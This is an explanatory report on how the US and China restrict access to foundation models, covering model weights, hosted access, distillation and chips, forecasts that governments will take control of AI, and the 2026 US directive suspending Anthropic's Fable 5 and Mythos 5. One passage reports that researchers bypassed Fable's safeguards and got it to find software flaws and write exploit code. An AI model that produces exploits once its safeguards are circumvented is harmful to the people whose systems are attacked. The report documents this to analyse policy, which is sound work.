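# Great-Power Control of Foundation Models: Does Restricting Access Slow a Rival's AI Progress?

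## What it means to restrict access to a foundation model

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks, from translation to writing software. The models behind Claude, GPT and Kimi are examples. The United States and China now treat their most capable models as national assets, and both have begun to limit who may use, download or learn from them. Their main legal tool is the export control, which requires a licence to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Whether such limits slow the other country's progress depends on what a government withholds and on what "slow" means.

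The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep their strongest models on their own servers. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu). Several of these publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes them as cheaper and more customisable competitors to the closed American models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that developers in both countries want. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues American export controls. In China, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issue a catalogue of technologies whose export the state prohibits or restricts (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, Global Times,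 2026).

### How developers make a model, and what it costs them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of a foundation model into stages that draw on different resources. Developers first collect an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet, then filter out duplicates and harmful material, which takes a lot of human labour.

Pre-training comes next. The model is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, or weight. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge, stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run and modify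 the model.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and reward it for answers that people prefer and for correct results on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. This stage needs less compute (the chips and chip-hours used to train, test and run models) than pre-training, but much more skilled labour. Developers have begun to replace some of that labour with data that other models generate. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in capability came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

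Deployment makes the model available to users. The developer adds an interface, filters and tools, and runs the system on servers. Every answer uses chip time, so a chip shortage limits a company after training as well as during it.

This outline leaves out ideas, an input that is expensive because a developer has to find out what works before committing to a big training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

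A follower can skip some of that search because the leader has already done it, a gain economists call a spillover. In the extreme case, a company that already knew every answer could have repeated OpenAI's final runs for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent. Real followers are far from that extreme. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, so both companies still spent most of it on other work. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers search less, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its video models. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide error margins, so it can't show how much a follower saves.

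### The things a state can withhold

A rival without the **weights** lacks the finished product of all these stages. With them, it can run the model on its own hardware, retrain it for its own purposes, remove its safeguards and study its design, all where the developer can't observe it. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned that developers in rival countries could take American open-weight models and put the money they saved on training into better products or military uses. It also noted that other leading labs had built comparable models using the architecture and training process of Llama 2, from the American company Meta. NTIA relied on evidence from 2024 and earlier, and Chinese companies have since become major suppliers of open-weight models.

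Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies that others have stored. But developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and code private, and as Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a downloaded model benefits only those who have the infrastructure and training to use it. Most of the strongest models' weights stay private because companies choose not to release them. Governments can also restrict access by law. A US rule of January 2025, which Washington later dropped, included controls on closed model weights, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Restricting access also requires protecting weights from theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

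**Hosted access** means using a model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), while the developer keeps the weights. A rival that is cut off loses the work the model would have done, including work on the rival's own AI research, and the chance to probe the model's behaviour for clues about how it was built. The size of the loss depends on the next best model the rival can get, and is small if a domestic model is nearly as good. Hosted access also leaves the developer with some control. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers using its models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines.

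A developer can sell access to a model and still restrict the use of its **outputs** by trying to stop customers from training a competing model on its answers, which is called distillation. If this works, the rival keeps a useful tool but loses a source of training data. It is hard to enforce because an answer looks the same whatever the customer plans to do with it, and because answers can end up on the open web. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. Denain and Wu treat this as very weak evidence of distillation, because the model might have picked up Claude's text from the web. Keeping the strongest models for internal use or selected customers is more reliable, but the developer then gives up most of its sales.

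**Methods and researchers** are harder to restrict. Ideas leave a company through publications, gossip and staff who change jobs, and a rival may need only to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two cases. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasons at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. American law restricts some of this sharing. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export", with an exception for permanent residents. But the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* states that the regulations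 do not govern hiring. An American laboratory can therefore hire a Chinese engineer without a licence but may need one before showing that engineer a controlled design.

**Chips** are the only physical item here. A developer with too few of them runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A ban on chip sales does not stop companies from renting computing power in a third country. This is why American licence requirements depend on where a company is headquartered as well as where the goods are going (BIS, 2026). It is also why BIS issued a further rule against remote access in November 2026 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

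China's draft export controls of October 2026 show how a government can close one of these channels and leave another open. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. A company in Texas could therefore send questions to a restricted Chinese model and collect the answers, but it would need Beijing's approval to run the model on its own servers. The draft does not ban open release either. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites a state-affiliated account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to publish models openly and license them overseas.

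The United States does nearly the reverse. Anyone in China with a good internet connection can download gpt-oss, two models OpenAI released in August 2025, but the US government bars the sale of the most advanced American chips to Chinese buyers. BIS now reviews applications to sell Nvidia's older H200 chip to China case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The channels also interact. NTIA argued that freely available weights could undercut chip controls, because a country that can download a strong model does not need to buy the hardware to train one. This is only partly true, because the country still needs chips to run the model for many users and many more to build a better one. A restriction may therefore appear to have failed only because another channel stayed open.

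### Three meanings of "slowing a rival"

People who say that restrictions slow a rival may have any of three claims in mind.

- **A lower rate of progress.** The rival's models improve less per year than they would have without the restriction.
- **A longer capability lag.** The lag is how long ago the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached, stood where the rival's best model stands today. If F(t) is the frontier at time t and R(t) the rival's best model, the lag L is the number of months for which F(t − L) = R(t).
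- **A wider relative lead.** The distance between the two sides, F(t) − R(t), is greater than it would have been without the restriction, after counting whatever the restriction cost the side that imposed it.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose capability can be measured on a single scale, both sides have been gaining 12 points a year, and the leader is 9 points ahead, so the rival trails by nine months. The table shows where the two sides stand two years later under different assumptions.

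| What happens | Leader's gain per year | Rival's gain per year | Lead after two years | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 points | 12 points | 9 points | 9 months |
| Restriction slows only the rival | 12 points | 10 points | 13 points | 13 months |
| Restriction slows both sides equally | 10 points | 10 points | 9 points | 11 months |
| Restriction slows the leader more | 8 points | 10 points | 5 points | 7.5 months |
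| Restriction has no effect, but the leader speeds up for other reasons | 16 points | 12 points | 17 points | 13 months |

The rival's rate of progress falls in all three cases where the restriction has an effect, but the leader ends up further ahead in only one of them. When both sides slow equally, the lag grows by two months even though the lead in points is unchanged, because a slower leader takes longer to gain the same number of points. In the last row, the lag grows by four months for reasons unrelated to the restriction, so someone who saw only the lag could not tell that case from a successful policy.

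Restricting access also has drawbacks for the side that does it. A company that turns away foreign customers loses revenue it could have spent on research. NTIA listed further losses for a country that holds back its open-weight models: fewer foreign users who build on its technology, weaker ties with allies that favour open models, and less influence over international standards. It also suggested that other states may not bother to develop their own models while they can use American ones, in which case cutting them off gives them a reason to start. Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute copy ideas from those with little, especially when the latter publish their models, so a leader that provokes its rival into secrecy loses access to some of those ideas. This exchange of ideas changes the relative lead only if one side gains more from it; if a technique doubles the efficiency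 of both sides, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

Most evidence bears on only one of the three claims. Experiments that train one model on another's answers can help estimate the rate of progress by showing how much faster a follower might improve. Benchmark scores for the best American and Chinese models measure the lag. Studies of how export controls affect the sales and research budgets of the exporting country's firms measure that country's losses, but usually don't examine the rival's models.

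All three claims compare the actual world with one in which the restriction did not exist, which nobody can observe. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the capability gap between Chinese companies and the frontier had not changed much, and guessed that this was because the compute gap had not changed much either. A steady gap is equally consistent with chip controls that did nothing and with controls that stopped China from catching up.

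## The argument that leading countries will take control of their models

Writers predicted that governments would take control of advanced AI several years before any government tried. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The most capable models will decide who holds military, cyber and economic power.
2. The leading country's advantage is small enough to lose.
3. A rival that can use, copy or learn from the leader's models will catch up sooner.
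4. The leading government can enforce limits on access, at a price it is willing to pay.
5. Leading governments will therefore impose such limits.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about how powerful models will be. If they are like ordinary software, a lead of a few months isn't worth a trade restriction, but if they are like nuclear weapons, almost any sacrifice looks acceptable. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that even a narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If models stay brilliant at mathematics and coding but poor at judgement or physical tasks, they argue, a government does better to spend its money on adoption.

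The claim about power has stronger and weaker versions. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which is one large enough to dominate the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written more mildly of "robust military superiority". The prediction requires only the weaker version, since governments already require licences to export fighter jets, which don't allow a country to dominate the world. The claim also doesn't have to be true, as long as officials believe it. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trailing substantially and that the United States wanted to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country could not lose the "AI arms race".

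A short lead makes access somewhat less valuable to a rival, because a rival only a few months behind can use its own model instead. The rival that would lose most from being cut off is far behind, and so threatens the lead least. The argument still holds if rivals are close *because* they have had access, which is what Anthropic claims.

### Four versions of the forecast

In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth gave three reasons why machine learning would force governments to act. It would create vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, make new weapons and cyberattacks possible, and speed up science as a whole. He thought the effect on science might be the most destabilising, because the country with the best AI might also be the first to build, say, a working fusion reactor. He listed nine measures governments could take, ranging from funding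 research, which was already common, to blocking foreign takeovers and partnerships and nationalising companies. He expected governments to use the drastic measures more often. He also thought laboratories might stop publishing some of their research, which would favour the largest countries and companies.

Governments have become more protective and laboratories more secretive, as he expected, but none of his nine measures was a limit on foreigners' use of models or their purchases of chips. He also thought that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could afford to compete directly with the United States and China, because the leading companies were then spending only hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that four American companies planned to spend a total of $650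 billion in 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more specific forecast in the chapter *IV. The Project* of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement might look more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than like outright nationalisation.

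Aschenbrenner set out his reasons in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He reasoned that if AI systems could get through decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years would give the same advantage, and that if AI began to improve itself very rapidly, a lead of months might be enough. He argued that China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster and by stealing American algorithms. In his view, only the intelligence agencies could help laboratories stop this theft, so the government would have to step in. He also thought a long lead would make development safer, because the leader could stop for six months and check that its systems were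 under control.

As of December 2026, the leading laboratories are still private competitors. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and the government has begun to decide when laboratories may release their models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

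Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could decide the balance of power, but they don't think one superpower can keep it from another. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would provoke its rivals into sabotage. The rivals would start with hacking and coerced insiders, and might strike data centres as a last resort. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

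They still want strict controls on chips and weights, mostly to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states. They argue that secrecy good enough to stop China would take years to achieve and would cripple the companies that attempted it, because at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals. The US government, however, has aimed its controls mainly at China. There is no public evidence that China has responded with sabotage, though a sabotaged training run might look much like an ordinary failed one.

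Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turns the argument into a policy proposal. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier through talent, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation from American models, and that Washington might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing those loopholes. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic hopes for, Washington has acted, and China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has not acted, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China gains the upper hand by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

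Anthropic gives no calculation behind the 12 to 24 months. That figure is a lag in capability, so faster American progress alone could produce it, and Anthropic expects models to speed up AI research. Anthropic would also gain commercially from the limits it asks for. It sells access to closed models, Chinese companies offer cheaper ones, and rules against distillation would protect its product. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the calculation. The scenarios can't be judged before 2028, although the American rule of November 2026 against remote access to chips addresses one of the loopholes Anthropic named.

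### The case for letting the world build on your models

In 2025 the US government moved away from restriction. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew the Biden administration's rule on AI exports, two days before it would have taken effect, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, said he wanted to make exports to like-minded partners as easy as possible, according to R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025). The administration's AI Action Plan then promoted exporting the whole American "technology stack", from chips to models and applications.

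One view is that a country gains influence when others build on its technology. A foreign company that adopts an American model pays an American developer, trains its staff on American tools and finds it expensive to switch later. Sullivan and Feldman, quoted in Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, describe the contest with China as largely a race to embed American systems abroad before rivals spread theirs. China is already competing for these customers with its open-weight models, even in the United States. Chan told Congress that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and he suggested that Washington consider paying American laboratories to develop their own open models.

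David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar case against the June 2026 restrictions. A year earlier, he wrote, Trump had said that the way to win the global AI race was to be pro-innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Sacks added. Axios noted that the US government might slow American laboratories while their Chinese competitors faced no such limit. Sacks believes in the race as firmly as those who want restrictions, so the belief that AI will decide national power is not enough to determine policy. A government also has to judge whether a particular limit would harm its rival more than its own companies.

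Supporters of restriction answer that a government can sell to friendly countries and refuse its rival. Anthropic recommends this, arguing that American infrastructure abroad would deny Chinese companies the footholds they need. The answer works well for rules that affect only Chinese buyers, but less well for the June measures, which also kept models from customers at home and in friendly countries. A company in Japan or Brazil that has seen the US government suspend a model has a reason to keep a Chinese one as a backup.

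The two camps disagree most sharply over selling chips to China itself. Janet Egan and James Sanders argue that sales of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips threaten a key advantage of American AI, according to a summary by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* criticises Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for saying that it "does not matter" which country gets there first. Nvidia profits when both countries buy its chips, but companies can also profit from the opposite view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China and then won defence contracts, including one of up to $10 billion for the software company Palantir and one of $249 million for Wang's Scale AI.

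### Whether power comes from the best model or from wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that having the best technology has ever determined which economy leads. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have many uses and combine well with other inventions. Ding attributes economic leadership to spreading such a technology through the whole economy fastest, rather than to dominating a new industry, as in older theories. He argues that this requires a broad base of competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones.

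Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review Ding's historical cases in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries and overtook Britain. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, which then had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

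If AI follows this pattern, withholding the best model achieves little. China can do without it as long as good models reach its factories, hospitals and offices, and the United States gains little from having it if American firms are slow to use it. Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI, but he worries that officials preoccupied with leaks will weaken that advantage, for instance by turning away Chinese students who would have joined the American engineering workforce.

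Daniel Drezner objects that the theory can identify the crucial technologies only in hindsight, and that the effects it describes take decades, too long for any government to plan around. Ding replies that researchers can spot such technologies early, for example by counting how many classes of patent use their vocabulary, and that the theory already helps leaders see what not to do. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the harder question of whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. A country with such a technology might benefit from it without first training a generation of engineers. Ding's reply doesn't settle this question.

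Ding's theory is also mainly about economic growth, as he told a US Senate committee (Ding, 2023), whereas a model that could shut down an electricity grid would matter as soon as someone was ready to use it. Much therefore depends on how quickly a state can turn a better model into power. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a slim lead militarily meaningless because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Anthropic, however, says that a government could field a new capability in "weeks, not years".

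Both could be right about different capabilities. Government hackers can start using a program that finds software flaws on the day they get it, whereas a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and tactics. Anthropic's best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Yet Axios reported in June 2026 that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models in cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, the United States has no lead in the field where a few months' lead would matter most.

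Other critics think it is wrong to picture AI competition as a race. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser, in *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (The Cipher Brief, 2026), argue that Washington has misdiagnosed the competition by borrowing its strategy from the races to build the atomic bomb and to dominate space. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin grants that the concerns about China are genuine but questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Colin Kahl, in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs), similarly criticises the government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. According to Chan, Chinese officials want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. A ban on access to frontier models would therefore deny China something that is not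 its planners' top priority.

Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. It names domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience as fronts of the competition alongside model intelligence. It puts intelligence first because better models win more customers and help build their own successors. But in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, the lead strengthens itself year after year, which in practice is hard to distinguish from a finish line.

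### Whether the benefits leak out anyway

Someone who thinks frontier models are decisive may still doubt that any country can keep them to itself. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argues that the West's lead in AI will not hold. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to keep a lead large enough to spread its values unchallenged for long. Chan gives likely reasons why Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind despite the export controls: more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation.

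Anthropic answers that most items on such a list are loopholes, which a government can close. Chan agrees that distillation campaigns are serious and that the United States should prevent them, but he thinks they explain only part of China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and American researchers recognise genuine innovations in what Chinese laboratories publish. He also argues that export controls slow China in the near term but push it to build its own chip industry, which may speed up its chip development later. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began and has still achieved little. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, measured in total processing power.

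The dispute is hard to settle in general terms because leaks vary in speed. If a new capability reaches China after three months whatever Washington does, limits achieve nothing. If limits extend the delay to fifteen months, they matter a great deal on Aschenbrenner's timetable and hardly at all on Ding's.

### Predicting restriction, recommending it and making it work

People who expect governments to restrict their models may not want them to, and those who do want it may not know whether it will slow a rival. Hogarth expected restriction but called nationalism a dangerous path. He hoped AI would become a global public good, although he wanted Britain to protect its own AI companies in the meantime. Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", but also calls a government project the only sane option.

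*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that a forecast of this kind helps construct the threat it describes. It draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when influential people persuade others to treat it as one. On this view, officials may restrict models partly because writers told them that national survival was at stake. The forecast would then come true without its premises being any more likely. Ding similarly thinks that officials in Washington are guarding American breakthroughs because of a mistaken theory of how countries become powerful.

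The argument only partly explains China's behaviour. China's best models trail the leading ones, so it has less of an advantage to protect. Yet it drafted export controls on AI in October 2026, so it must have other motives as well.

Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, found that most countries had not adopted nationalist AI policies, and that those which had tended to be wealthy and already strong in AI. This fits the prediction that leading countries will take control of their models. But Aaronson thinks such policies are a mistake. She suggests that American limits on China may be a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, one that benefits a country at others' expense, and warns that such policies can break trade rules and erode trust between nations. She says only that limiting a competitor's access to funds, data or computing power "might" slow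 it down.

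## The controls that the United States and China have adopted

The US government wrote its first rule on access to model weights in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. Since then it has acted mostly through private letters and requests to individual companies. China has used travel restrictions, talks with its leading developers and a draft addition to its list of controlled technologies. Some of these measures are meant to hold back a rival and others to keep a dangerous tool away from hackers.

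### The American rule on model weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule was meant to hinder American adversaries from developing advanced models. One part restricted the spread of large chip clusters and gave each country an allocation of processing power. The other added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the US control list to cover the weights of certain closed models.

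According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days at full speed. The licence requirement applied worldwide, to friendly countries as well as China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad, using a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. It warned American cloud companies that the US subsidiary of a foreign company could get around the rule by paying for a training run and then receiving the weights.

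The rule exempted open-weight models, so it would have bound only companies that already kept their weights secret and had no plans to hand them to a Chinese competitor. For those companies, it would mostly have affected where they could store their weights, such as whether they could use data centres abroad.

The Commerce Department began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, before companies had to comply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told his officials not to enforce it, and the department promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of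 non-enforcement. Either way, the department had no usable list entry for AI models when it wanted to restrict two of them a year later.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the order is about defending American computer systems. It refers to theft by "adversaries" but does not mention China.

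The order gave officials 60 days to set up a review of new models, which works as follows:

1. The government tests a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

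All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

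The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter was much broader than any earlier one. It covered all foreigners except lawful permanent residents of the United States, so it applied to a Chinese laboratory, a British bank and a Canadian programmer in Seattle alike.

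It also took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about such users, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to justify a licence requirement that covers every foreigner. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the department had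 in mind, according to Harvard Law Review.

A more basic legal question is whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The rule on deemed exports applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. A person who uses Fable over the internet sees its answers but not its weights, design or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Some members of Congress seem to agree that BIS lacks the power to control remote access, because they have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to grant it.

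The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a rival can rebuild part of a model from its answers, selling those answers transfers some of the technology. Harvard Law Review objects that the law already covers a similar case. Programmers write software as source code, and computers run it as object code. Engineers can work backwards from object code to source code with a lot of effort, yet the regulations do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers could instead count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

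No court has ruled on whether hosted access counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If hosted access does count, the government can cut off any country from any American model by letter; otherwise, Congress would have to pass a law first.

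### Why the government acted, and why it stopped

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. If that finding is correct, cutting off Chinese users did not deprive them of the ability to find these flaws with AI.

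Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the evaluation. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences, did not have to approve the letter.

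The government removed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

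*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The order is no longer in force, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring it back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

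### From a voluntary review to something like a licence

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

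No legal order backed the request, and OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a developer. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In July the government reportedly went further. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing which outside organisations got early access to their most capable cybersecurity models. CNBC reported that the White House would now have to explicitly approve these lists through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which relayed the story, also included a denial from a White House official, who said that the government does not approve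 AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, so its report is weaker evidence than the letter to Anthropic or OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6.

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its contents, citing sources briefed on meetings at the White House:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
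- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Many companies with less advanced models will probably not take part.

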